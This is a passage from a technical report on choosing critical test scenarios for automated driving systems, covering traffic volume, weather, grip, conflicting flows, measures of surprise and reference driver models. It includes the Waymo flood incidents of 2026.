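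But a minimum traffic volume can exclude quiet roads as well as empty ones. Junction B has 350 vehicles an hour in the two streams, so a rule that admits only junctions above 600 would drop it, even though each left turn there is more likely to end in a conflict than one at junction A. The rule would also make the same junction critical at eight in the morning but not at two in the afternoon, when traffic is lighter.

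The rule's drawback is clearer across a whole town. Suppose a town has five junctions like A and 60 like B. In an hour, the busy ones produce 40 conflicts and the quiet ones 180. A minimum of 600 vehicles would therefore exclude more than 80% of the conflicts, because it applies to each junction separately, regardless of how many quiet ones there are. The balance would be different in a town with a few large roads and almost no side streets, so a tester has to check it locally.

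The alternative is to let volume influence how much testing a scenario gets. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) takes this approach and prioritizes scenarios that are both common and difficult. A tester who divided 110 runs between a junction like A and one like B in proportion to their hourly conflicts would assign 80 to A and 30 to B. Under the 600-vehicle rule, the tester would assign all 110 to A.

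A low weight can still exclude a scenario in practice. If a scenario has one 10,000th of the total weight and the tester has 1,000 runs, it will probably get none. The 2019 paper gives the example of a meteor hitting a car, which is extremely dangerous but so rare that testing it would reveal almost nothing about overall safety. Few people would object to leaving out meteors, but a lorry on a remote farm road would also be left out if it had the same weight. Anybody who believes that traffic volume should never exclude a scenario therefore has to reserve a few runs for rare ones, regardless of their weight.

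Weighting junctions also requires better data than applying a threshold. To apply a minimum of 600, a tester only needs to know whether a junction meets it. To weight the junction, the tester needs the hourly flows for each movement and the routes the ADS will use. At the average driver's rates, a taxi that turns left 20 times a day at A and once at B would have 0.8 conflicts a day at A and 0.06 at B, so A deserves nearly all the attention for that taxi, however many other people use B.

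Minimum volumes do make sense for collecting data, since a camera team will record enough conflicts much sooner at A. They also make sense when the traffic itself is the difficulty, as in a merge into a crowded lane. The tester should then specify both density and speed, for example at least 30 vehicles per kilometre moving at 40 km/h. That equals at least 1,200 vehicles an hour, but the hourly figure alone would also allow widely spaced cars travelling at 100 km/h.

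## Setting limits for weather and visibility

"Heavy rain", like "heavy traffic", is open to interpretation as a test condition, as Rao, Deosthale and colleagues (2021) note in *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements*, a study for the US road-safety regulator. American weather observers use the term for more than 7.6 mm an hour. Britain's Met Office uses it for more than 4 mm an hour of steady rain, or more than 10 mm an hour in showers. The 5 mm/h of rain in the concrete left-turn scenario would therefore be heavy in Britain if it fell steadily, but moderate in the United States.

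Bad weather degrades what the sensors detect, reduces the grip of the tyres and changes how other people drive, so a single number can't define it.

### Measures and published limits

Rain rate, visibility distance and the position of the sun indicate how much the sensors' performance is likely to degrade. The friction coefficient, roughly the tyres' maximum braking force divided by the vehicle's weight, describes grip. Weather instruments do not measure how other people drive, so the tester has to measure the speeds of other vehicles and the time gaps between them, then compare these with dry-weather values for the same road.

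Most published weather and visibility limits serve purposes other than selecting critical scenarios. PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, defines terms for describing an operational design domain (ODD). Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and FMVSS 127, a US safety standard, set conditions for testing automatic emergency braking, mainly to keep bad weather from affecting the results.

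| Quantity | Published limits |
| --- | --- |
| Rain rate | PAS 1883: heavy from 7.6 to 50 mm/h, violent from 50 to 100 mm/h |
| Visibility distance | Meteorologists' definition of fog: below 1,000 m. Euro NCAP's usual test condition: above 1,000 m |
| Position of the sun | FMVSS 127: no daylight test towards or away from a sun that is less than 15° high and within 25° of the car's line of travel |
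| Friction coefficient | Rao and colleagues: 0.1 to 1 as a starting range for scenarios. Euro NCAP's usual test surface: at least 0.9 |
| Other people's speeds and gaps | No limit in any of these documents |

For weather and sun angle, Rao and colleagues give no numerical range and simply enter "all applicable".

Weather limits that keep tests repeatable are a poor guide to where danger begins. Euro NCAP does not test in fog with a visibility of 800 m, but such fog hardly affects a car travelling at 50 km/h, which can stop in about 28 m on dry asphalt. The American sun rule is more useful because a tester looking for difficult left turns can test the sun positions it excludes. At a latitude of 50° around the equinox, the sun is less than 15° high for about an hour and a half after sunrise and again before sunset, when many people are driving to or from work.

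The tester also has to specify how long to measure and where. If 10 mm of rain falls in ten minutes and then stops, the rate is 60 mm/h over those ten minutes but 10 mm/h over the hour. PAS 1883 would classify the first as violent and the second as heavy. Waymo (2022) explained that weather stations are typically at airports and can miss conditions a short distance away. One station in its area is on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the local clouds, so it can't detect the fog below. Waymo therefore used its cars as mobile weather stations. This gives better measurements, but an authority that relies on them depends on data from the vehicle under test to determine whether that vehicle's limit has been reached.

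### What rain, fog and sun do to sensors

Visibility distance describes how far a human eye can see, but the same fog affects different sensors differently. Meteorologists define it as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Suppose visibility is 200 m and a dark car is 100 m away. Lidar light travels 200 m to the car and back, so only about 5% as much returns as in clear air. Light from the scene travels only 100 m to a camera, so the car keeps about 22% (the square root of 5%) of its contrast with the background. The lidar figure assumes that fog scatters infrared light about as strongly as visible light, which is roughly true. Radar waves are much longer and pass through fog with little loss.

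A visibility limit of 200 m could be too lax for a vehicle that depends on lidar and too strict for one that can rely on radar. The approval authority can still prescribe the same fog for every vehicle, but a developer needs to know the distance at which each sensor detects an oncoming car or a pedestrian in that fog.

Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) sorts such effects by their physical cause. Weather can weaken the signal from an object, add noise, or add an unwanted signal, such as laser light reflected by raindrops. For cameras, the association also rates each effect as small, medium or large:

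| Effect on a camera | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Rain, snow or fog in front of the object | Large |
| Snow or ice stuck in front of the camera | Large |
| Film of water on the road in heavy rain | Large |
| Snow covering part of a lane marking | Large |
| Late-afternoon sun shining towards the camera | Medium |
| Lamps or sun reflected in water | Medium |
| Wiper blade hiding part of the image | Small |

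These ratings don't include rain rates or visibility distances, so a tester can use them to decide which effects to include but not how severe to make them. They also show why limits based on current weather miss some difficult conditions. On a sunny morning after a snowfall, the rain rate is zero and visibility may be 10 km, but the ADS may be unable to find the edge of its lane. Water on the road can reflect street lamps long after the rain has stopped. A scenario description should therefore record road conditions separately from precipitation.

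### The same time to collision on dry road and on ice

A limit is easier to set for grip, because its effect on braking follows from simple mechanics. The time to collision (TTC) needed to stop before a stationary obstacle is the reaction time plus the speed divided by twice the braking deceleration, as in the EU turning rule.

The maximum braking deceleration is about 9.8 m/s² times the friction coefficient. The table applies this limit to a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of one second.

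| Road (typical) | Braking | Friction needed | TTC needed | Stopping distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry asphalt | 7 m/s² | 0.71 | 2.0 s | 28 m |
| Wet asphalt | 5 m/s² | 0.51 | 2.4 s | 33 m |
| Ice | 1.5 m/s² | 0.15 | 5.6 s | 78 m |

Suppose a tester sets the cut-off for a critical event at 3 s. An obstacle that appears at exactly 3 s is about 42 m away. The vehicle stops with 14 m to spare on the dry road and about 8 m on the wet road, but on ice it hits the obstacle at about 38 km/h. An event at 5 s also ends in a collision on ice, but it wouldn't count as critical. A fixed cut-off therefore includes comfortable stops on dry roads while excluding some collisions on ice.

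The difference is even larger across Rao and colleagues' range for friction. The vehicle needs a TTC of 1.7 s at a coefficient of 1 and 8.1 s at 0.1. A tester who draws values evenly from that range will get few icy roads, because only about a ninth of it lies below 0.2, where stopping distance changes fastest.

Dividing the required deceleration by the available braking, as Westhofen and colleagues describe, handles this better than setting a separate TTC cut-off for each surface. For a 30 m gap closing at 10 m/s, the ratio is 24% on the dry road and 111% on the ice, so a single cut-off, such as 60%, can work in all weather. The friction is hard to know, however, and can change within a few metres where a tree shades the road. Engineers can measure it on a test track but usually have to estimate it for recordings from public roads. An estimate of 0.3 where the true value is 0.15 halves the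 ratio.

A careful driver would not drive at 50 km/h on ice. At about 28 km/h on ice, the vehicle needs 28 m to stop, the same distance as at 50 km/h on dry asphalt. The tester should therefore fix the obstacle's position and movement and the state of the road, but let the ADS choose the approach speed. If the test procedure prescribes 50 km/h, the ADS cannot make the most important decision, which is how fast to drive on the ice.

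Visibility and grip also have to appear in the same calculation, because a combination of fog and low friction could pass a separate threshold for each even though the vehicle can't stop in time. If fog lets the ADS detect a stationary obstacle only at 30 m, the vehicle can stop from 50 km/h on a dry road, but only from 47 km/h or less on a wet road and 29 km/h or less on ice.

### Other drivers, and roads that empty in the rain

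Human drivers also slow down in bad weather, some more than others. If the oncoming driver in the left-turn scenario slows from 50 to 40 km/h on a wet road, the car needs about 23 m to stop, which is less than at 50 km/h on a dry road. From 45 m away, it also reaches the crossing point 0.8 s later than it would at 50 km/h. The turn may then be no harder than on a dry day. On ice, 40 km/h is still far too fast. The variation between drivers adds its own difficulty, because an ADS that expects everyone to slow down may misjudge a driver who doesn't.

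Some people don't drive in bad weather, so hourly conflict counts can understate the danger. At junction A in the previous section, 200 left-turning and 800 oncoming vehicles produced 8 conflicts an hour. Suppose rain reduces both streams by a fifth and makes each possible encounter 50% more likely to become a conflict. The number of possible encounters falls from 160,000 to 102,400, and the number of conflicts falls to about 7.7 an hour. A tester who looks only at the hourly count would conclude that rain makes no difference, even though conflicts per 100 left turns rise from 4 to 4.8.

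National crash figures also don't show how much driving takes place in bad weather. Waymo (2019) cited a US Department of Transportation estimate that weather contributes to 21% of crashes. Suppose all of those crashes happened in bad weather. If a tenth of all driving takes place in such weather, the risk per mile is about 2.4 times as high as in good weather. If a fifth does, the risk is only about 6% higher. Without the mileage, the 21% figure can't be used to argue for or against a weather criterion.

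An ADS fleet's exposure to weather differs from that of private cars. The fleet may drive more in the rain, because people who leave their cars at home may call a taxi. But an operator can also park the whole fleet during a storm, and then its record contains hardly any evidence about storms. If the human benchmark includes those hours, the comparison also slightly favours the fleet. Testers should base the exposure figure on the hours in which the fleet will run, and should not treat a lack of storm crashes as evidence that the vehicles can handle storms.

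### Working backwards from a dangerous manoeuvre

A tester can start with a mistake and ask what would cause it, instead of starting with a list of weather types. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a TU Dortmund thesis written in collaboration with Volkswagen, does this for what it calls difficult environmental conditions, which are conditions an ADS might handle badly because of a weakness in its specification or design. The term also covers conditions other than weather, such as a jaywalker.

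Zhu distinguishes three types of condition: the presence or absence of something in the ODD, a particular behaviour, and an interaction between several things. In the left turn, fog would be a presence, a pedestrian stopping halfway across would be a behaviour, and low sun on a wet road would be an interaction. Zhu gives each type a fixed, machine-readable form so that testers can trace a result back to the condition that prompted the test.

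To find the conditions, experts model a scenario and derive the hazardous manoeuvres the vehicle could make in it, such as turning when it should wait. They then look for conditions that could lead to each manoeuvre. Zhu ran workshops in which specialists applied this method. Another method starts from disengagements, when the automated system hands over control or the safety driver takes over during a test drive, and reconstructs the scenario automatically from the vehicle's recordings. The tester then adds the conditions to existing scenarios after checking that they are compatible. Low sun, for example, is incompatible with a scenario set at noon in June.

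Using expert judgment and disengagements to choose weather for tests is better than working through every type of rain, because each condition comes with a reason to expect trouble. It also identifies combinations of conditions. However, experts can name only what they can imagine, and disengagements come only from places and weather in which someone was willing to drive. Testers also still have to find the limit for each condition. If experts name spray as a reason the ADS might miss an oncoming car, testers have to increase the spray step by step until the ADS begins to miss it.

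### Flooded streets in 2026

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) described the company's system as able to drive in rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. Waymo was still preparing for snow and had driven tens of thousands of miles for this in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It used closed courses to practise losing grip on ice, and simulation for rare events such as snow in New Orleans. Its vehicles distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road and reduce speed, acceleration and braking when they detect low traction. The company said it sets guidelines for each place but published no rain rate, visibility or friction value at which it stops driving.

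On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but slowed down and kept going. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the flood swept it into a creek. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless systems and, as an interim remedy, used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when there was a risk of flooding.

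A month later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and another empty car got stuck. Floodwater briefly held up "a handful" of others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026), and Waymo stopped the service for a week. Waymo tracked the storm that hit San Francisco on 18 November and reduced its fleet beforehand. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere before the company suspended service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams. Five days later, Waymo stopped Bay Area service before the next storm arrived, citing forecasts of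 heavy rain and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

These cases count against using an official alert as the limit, because an alert covers a wide area and may come too late for a particular underpass. Waymo had used such a limit on Christmas Day 2025, when it paused service in San Francisco because of a flash flood warning. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in San Antonio when the car drove into the water. In Atlanta, the car was stuck before the weather service had issued any warning, watch or advisory and before Waymo's internal triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

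Rain rate is not a much better measure, because the depth of water on a street also depends on drains, slopes and, near the coast, the tide. A high tide can flood a road on a dry day. Rao and colleagues sensibly list flooding separately from rain. For a flood scenario, the tester should specify the depth and flow of the water where the ego vehicle meets it, and the distance at which the vehicle could first detect it. The test also has to check what the ADS does after detecting the water, since the car in San Antonio had detected it.

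### Whether weather is enough to make a scenario critical

The Japanese manufacturers sort scenarios by cause. Under this approach, bad weather alone can be enough to make a scenario critical, because it is a risk factor even on an empty road. The EU definition mentions heavy rain and low sun but also requires emergency operation.

One good reason to give weather independent weight is that a storm affects every vehicle in a city at once. A rare fault in how an ADS judges gaps will cause mistakes scattered over months, whereas a fault that appears in heavy rain may cause dozens of identical vehicles to make the same mistake within an hour, while the emergency services are busy. Tests that examine one conflict at a time do not show this clustering.

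The opposing view is that weather only modifies a scenario that something else makes difficult. Régnier and colleagues follow this view in their procedure for evaluating AI components. They generate the scenario from the ODD and the events the vehicle must respond to, generate adverse conditions separately, then combine the two into test cases. A tester can run the same left turn in rain and in fog and attribute any drop in detection to the weather, but only if they also run it dry.

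Other test designers leave weather out of their traffic scenarios. The Japanese association's catalogue has 58 combinations of road layout, ego manoeuvre and other vehicles' movements, with weather in separate parts of the framework. The three concrete left-turn tests that Rao and colleagues take from a draft NHTSA procedure specify only the speeds of the two vehicles. The main justification is practical, because adding four levels of rain, three of visibility and three of grip would turn the 58 combinations into 2,088, even before speeds are varied, and rain is difficult to repeat outdoors. But testers have to add weather to the traffic scenarios at a later stage, or they will miss faults that appear only when the two are combined.

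Treating weather as a modifier seems right for most driving, because otherwise hours of rain with nobody nearby would fill the test catalogue with uneventful trips. But the rule fails if the tester requires a conflict with another road user. The car in San Antonio was the only road user involved, so TTC and post-encroachment time (PET) were undefined, yet it ended up in a creek. Ice on a steep hill and strong gusts on a bridge can also cause harm when no other road user is involved.

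A workable rule is to treat a scenario as critical, and include the weather in its description, if an ADS that drove as it does on a clear, dry day would hit something, leave the road or need emergency braking. Otherwise, the weather is only background. This rule includes floods but excludes drizzle on an empty road. It applies equally to every manufacturer if the authority fixes the dry-day behaviour in advance.

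### A shower outside the operational design domain

Régnier and colleagues use the label "failure scenario" when a shuttle is caught in a shower outside its ODD. The label makes some sense even though nothing on the vehicle has broken, because the expected response is the same as after a fault. The shuttle should detect that it can't continue normally and bring itself to a safe stop. The case fits more exactly under the EU regulation, whose performance requirements have a separate paragraph on driving at the boundaries of the ODD.

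The shower needs a separate test, whichever heading the tester uses. Rao and colleagues suggest using worsening weather to show how an ADS changes its driving and approaches the point where it must fall back to a safe state. If a shuttle's limit is 10 mm/h, for example, the tester could raise the rain from 5 to 20 mm/h over two minutes and record when the ADS detects the change, how it slows and where it stops. The stopping place matters because a vehicle that halts in the middle of a flooded junction protects its passengers but puts everybody behind it at risk. A pedestrian may also step out while the shuttle is stopping, so a shower outside the ODD can include an ordinary critical scenario.

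Leaving such cases out would let a manufacturer remove a hard test by narrowing the ODD. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo's interim remedy removed faster roads with a raised flood risk from its approved scope of operation. The precaution was reasonable, but a tester who selected only scenarios inside the new limits would have dropped the flood test immediately after a car had failed it. A month later, the car in Atlanta met the same hazard before the fleet had received any instruction to avoid it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told reporters that pausing was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. Until then, testers should keep scenarios with any weather that can arrive faster than the operator can withdraw its vehicles,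 even if the ODD excludes it.

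## Defining unexpected interactions and conflicting flows

Conflict frequency, traffic volume and weather describe a place or a period, while the fourth criterion, unexpected behaviour across the ego vehicle's path, describes an interaction between road users. To apply it, testers first need to know which road users' paths meet. A cyclist who rides erratically is no danger to the ego vehicle if their paths never meet.

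### Listing the paths that meet

Conflicting flows are streams of road users whose paths cross, merge or diverge. At a crossroads with one lane in each direction and no banned turns, drivers on each of the four roads can turn left, go straight on or turn right. This gives 12 movements and 66 pairs of movements. A pair diverges if both movements start on the same road, merges if both end on the same road, and crosses if the paths intersect in between. Of the 66 pairs, 12 diverge, 12 merge and 16 cross. The other 26, such as two opposing right turns, never meet.

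Crossing paths tend to lead to side impacts, merging paths to sideswipes, and diverging paths to rear-end collisions when the driver in front slows to turn.

Pedestrians add another 24 pairs, because six of the 12 movements pass over the crossing on each road, three entering the junction and three leaving it. Cyclists in the lane follow the same movements as cars. Cyclists on a path beside the road cross where pedestrians do, but much faster and sometimes from both directions, so they need their own entries.

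For the ego vehicle's left turn, the list looks like this:

| Relation | Road users the ego vehicle can meet |
| --- | --- |
| Crossing | Oncoming vehicles going straight; vehicles from the left going straight; vehicles turning left out of either side road |
| Merging | Vehicles from the right going straight; oncoming vehicles turning right |
| Diverging | Following vehicles that go straight or turn right |
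| Pedestrians | People crossing the road it leaves; people crossing the side street it enters |
| Cyclists | Riders in any of the lanes above; riders on a path across either road, in either direction |

The European Commission's turning rule separates merging from crossing in the same way. When the ego vehicle merges, the smallest permitted time to collision (TTC) depends on the speeds of both vehicles, since both will soon be travelling in the same direction. When the ego vehicle crosses another stream of traffic, the limit depends only on the other vehicle's speed.

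Traffic lights separate many of these pairs of flows. It is better to mark those pairs as protected than to delete them, because the conflict returns when a driver runs a red light.

A list based on lanes still has gaps. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo builds a similar list. The company combines types of road user, starting points, end points, manoeuvres and traffic controls, drops the combinations that can't conflict, and compares the rest with records of human crashes. It then reviewed 419 simulated collisions, based on test drives in which the safety driver had taken over, and found that its scenarios did not cover 106 of them. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the list did not include. Testers should therefore add the kerb, driveways and parked vehicles to their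 starting points.

### Left turns on the road and on a test track

Once testers know which paths meet, they need to know how people behave there. *Analysis of Unprotected Intersection Left-Turn Conflicts based on Naturalistic Driving Data* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied left turns across oncoming traffic, using recordings from 2009 and 2010, mostly from Michigan and Ohio. The recordings came from sixteen cars and ten lorries fitted with forward-facing radar and used for everyday driving. In every case, the instrumented vehicle was going straight and another vehicle turned left in front of it. The cars recorded 1,055 such turns, about one every 200 miles, and the lorries recorded 5,780, about one every 100 miles.

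For each turn, the researchers recorded both vehicles' speeds at the moment the turning vehicle crossed the oncoming vehicle's path. They also recorded the distance and time the oncoming vehicle still needed to reach that point. Drivers left wider margins in front of lorries and turned more slowly.

None of these measures differed significantly between summer and winter. This is weak evidence about snow, because "winter" meant December to March regardless of road conditions, and only 15% of the car driving was in freezing temperatures. Wang and colleagues suggest that road crews may have cleared the snow quickly, or that the drivers avoided the worst weather.

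The sample also includes only completed turns, not cases where a driver saw a gap and waited, so a tester can learn from it which gaps drivers accept but not which they refuse. Some accepted gaps are shorter than European rules would allow an ADS to take. In one example, the oncoming vehicle was 2.3 seconds from the crossing point and kept a nearly constant speed. Under the EU turning rule, an ADS could make that turn only if the oncoming vehicle was travelling at less than about 17 km/h. Most oncoming vehicles in the study were travelling at between 43 and 72 km/h.

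In recordings like these, the other driver can't respond to a new ADS. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *Real-world Troublemaker*, using a test track at Tongji University in Shanghai. They sent a remotely controlled dummy car straight across a junction while an automated car turned left in front of it. The dummy drives at a constant 3 m/s in the conventional version of the test, while in the new version a computer keeps adjusting its speed to maintain a conflict.

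The computer weighs three things: how small the time gap between the cars will be at the crossing point (70%), how smoothly the dummy car drives (20%) and how well it keeps to its route (10%). It also assumes that the automated car will respond to each move in the way that best keeps its own progress smooth and safe. If both cars keep waiting for each other, the computer ends the interaction after 10 seconds.

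The smallest post-encroachment time (PET) differed from the planned value by an average of 2.1 seconds in the conventional test and 0.73 seconds in the new one, over at least 30 valid runs with each method. The researchers also compared two ways of choosing test conditions. Severe conflicts, with a PET below 2.3 seconds, occurred in 20% of runs when conditions were drawn as they occur in real traffic and in 90% when the draw favoured dangerous conditions, but this comparison used only 20 sets of conditions.

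A tester who oversamples severe conflicts in this way has to correct for it before estimating risk. Suppose an ADS fails in three of 18 severe conflicts and in neither of two milder ones. The raw failure rate is 15%. But if severe conflicts make up 20% of real encounters, the estimated failure rate in real traffic is 3/18 × 20%, or about 3%.

The adaptive dummy suits developers looking for faults. In one run, the automated car turned first and left so little room that the dummy had to brake, which a tester watching only the automated car might have missed. The dummy is less suitable for approval because it responds differently to each vehicle, so two manufacturers would not face the same test. The speeds were also low. The dummy travelled at 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), far slower than the oncoming traffic in the American recordings. The researchers also left out weather.

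### Rare, against the rules or badly predicted

People use "unexpected" in at least three ways when they describe behaviour such as a driver speeding up just as the ego vehicle starts to turn. They may mean that the behaviour is statistically rare, that another road user started the conflict or broke a rule, or that the behaviour contradicted what a driver or an ADS had predicted. The table gives examples for a quiet suburb.

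| Event | Rare | Against the rules | Contrary to a good prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A driver changes lanes abruptly without signalling | No | Yes | Usually |
| A person walks up to the kerb, looks round and crosses away from the crossing | No | In some countries | No |
| A crowd of 30 people crosses on a green light | Yes | No | No |
| A driver runs a light that has been red for ten seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

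How rare an interaction is depends on the location. Before Waymo expanded from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it found eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new area. Scooters and skateboards passing close to the car at more than 5 m/s were 17 times as frequent. Encounters with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs. A tester who defines "unexpected" as rare would therefore include crowds in the suburbs and leave them out in San Francisco, although a person who breaks out of a crowd into the road is just as dangerous in both places. Rarity also depends on the type of vehicle, since a margin that drivers often accept in front of a car may be unusual in front of a lorry.

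Asking who started the conflict defines unexpected interactions more consistently. Kusano and colleagues define the initiator as the road user whose surprising action starts the conflict, and the responder as the one who then has to act. The initiator need not break a rule or do anything rare. A sudden lane change counts, as does running a red light at high speed.

Under this definition, an ADS that misjudges the gap and turns left in front of an oncoming car is the initiator. A catalogue of conflicts that other road users initiate will therefore include a driver who turns left across the ego vehicle's path, but not the ego vehicle's own misjudged left turn.

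Using traffic rules instead would make much ordinary behaviour count as unexpected. The European Commission's regulation lists events for deriving nominal scenarios, including pedestrians and cyclists crossing away from a marked crossing. The vehicle is expected to respond as it would at a marked crossing, by yielding, slowing down or stopping. The regulation therefore treats some rule-breaking as part of normal traffic, which seems right for urban driving.

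The comparison with a prediction is the most useful of these meanings for choosing tests, because a driver who expects something can prepare for it. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires a prediction and a way to measure how wrong that prediction was.

### Putting a number on surprise

Information theory has a standard measure called surprisal. If a model gave an event the probability p, then

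surprisal = −log₂ p,

measured in bits. Suppose the ADS has tracked the pedestrian along the pavement and gives an 80% chance that she will cross. If she does, the surprisal is 0.3 bits. If a parked van hides her and the ADS gives a 1% chance that somebody will step out from behind it, the same steps have a surprisal of 6.6 bits.

A related measure, Bayesian surprise, is the amount by which an observation changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible outcomes. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability). If the pedestrian turns her head and the chance that she will cross rises from 10% to 60%, the Bayesian surprise is about 1.1 bits. Events that are improbable but irrelevant don't count towards this measure. For example, a plastic bag may blow along an unpredictable path, with a very high surprisal, without changing the ADS's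 predictions of what the pedestrian will do.

Both measures need a cut-off. Surprisal also requires the tester to divide the road into cells, because a car can be in infinitely many positions, each with a probability of zero. Making the cells a tenth as long adds about 3.3 bits to a typical surprisal, even if the car behaves the same way. Testers can compare surprisal values only if they use the same grid and the same prediction model.

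The choice of model matters even more. If testers use the predictions of the ADS under test, few interactions will count as unexpected for an ADS that gives everything a moderate probability, and many will for one that makes confident mistakes. This helps developers find those mistakes, but an authority needs to use the same published model for every vehicle.

Waymo uses surprise in a different way, to decide how soon a good driver should react. Its response-time model, which Engström and colleagues fitted to human driving data in 2022, is a straight line:

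response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event until the evidence for it is complete. With an invented intercept of 0.5 seconds and a slope of 0.5, a driver would react in 0.7 seconds to a car that swerves within 0.4 seconds, but in 1.5 seconds to one that takes two seconds to drift over. This is a sensible alternative to a fixed reaction time, because people respond faster to a sudden and obvious threat. But someone must still decide when the event started, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying the model to some scenarios takes expert judgement.

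### Whether a competent driver could have prevented the crash

Some surprising events are unfair tests because no driver could stop in time, such as when a pedestrian steps out two metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Testers therefore replay the event with a reference driver, a model of a competent human driver, controlling the ego vehicle. If the model avoids the collision, the collision was preventable and the ADS should avoid it too.

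UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, includes two such models as guidance. The simpler one does not respond to a car in the next lane until the car has moved more than 0.375 m from the middle of that lane. It then allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts, and it brakes only if the TTC is below two seconds. Full braking, at about 7.6 m/s², takes another 0.6 seconds to build up. The other model uses fuzzy logic, which grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of applying a single cut-off. It predicts whether the two paths will meet and brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 4 m/s² for a possible danger and 6 m/s² for an imminent one.

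Both models are supposed to represent a "competent and careful" driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested them on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. They reconstructed each event from video and radar recordings and replaced the human driver's braking with each model's response. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

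| | Simple model | Fuzzy model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Start of braking compared with the human driver (median) | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

All three of the simple model's collisions involved a car that moved sideways quickly, because the model brakes only after a fixed delay of 1.15 seconds. In that time, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s moves about 0.6 m, but a car swerving at 2 m/s moves 2.3 m and may already be largely in the ego vehicle's lane. The fuzzy model sometimes reacted too early, to small movements well before the lane change. In five events it reacted more than two seconds before the human driver, and it once braked for a car two lanes away.

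The human drivers were bound to do well in this comparison because nobody collides in a near-crash. That bias is probably small, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were average drivers at best. If so, a careful driver should have done better than they did, but the simple model did worse. A sample of 38 is too small to establish how often the model would fail, but the model's three collisions show that it sometimes classifies a crash as unpreventable when an ordinary person prevented it.

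If the model reacts too late, the test standard allows an ADS to crash where people would not. A model that reacts too early can require an ADS to avoid crashes that no person could, for example because the model had already slowed down for a harmless wobble before the other car swerved. An ADS tuned to match that model might often brake for harmless wobbles, risking rear-end collisions when other drivers follow closely.

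### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo sets a higher standard than that of an ordinary driver. Its reference model, NIEON, represents a driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes on the conflict", which nobody maintains all the time because everyone sometimes looks away. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, replacing the responding driver with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

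Waymo's tests cover only conflicts that other road users start. For the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues report more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. In one scenario, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing, and in another, a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery lorry. Waymo runs all the scenarios in simulation, mostly with sensor data it recorded on a test track. It repeats about 70 on the track with dummies to check that the simulation doesn't make the ADS look better than it is.

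The company sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user, and into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the ADS must have no more collisions and no more events with a high risk of serious injury than the reference driver model. The risk threshold is stricter for child pedestrians (1.5%) than for other pedestrians (10%). The reference driver model also reacts faster in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which makes it harder to match.

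The ADS doesn't have to match the model in every scenario, partly because the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right for the model and keeps the best result, which no driver can do. Comparing results by group therefore seems reasonable, and using 35 groups keeps good results with cars from offsetting bad results with cyclists. But within a group, the ADS can still offset a crash that the model avoids by avoiding a crash that the model has.

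Waymo also checks that the scenarios are worth running by slowing the reference driver's reactions in steps and testing whether the collision rate changes by more than chance would explain. If it doesn't, the scenarios in that group are mostly too easy or impossible, and the team adds more. This is a good way to set the difficulty of a test catalogue because it uses only the reference driver and so can't favour the ADS.

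The ADS met the standard for both collisions and serious injuries. Waymo repeated the whole evaluation with simulated light fog, but Kusano and colleagues report no separate result for it. They also don't give the number of collisions in each group, so outsiders can't tell by how much the ADS passed. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the result can't be used to estimate crashes per mile. The tests also don't estimate whether a following driver would hit the ADS after it brakes.

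A simple count of collisions can be hard to interpret. In one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, a new version of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the group still met the standard.

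### The legal limits for cutting in and crossing

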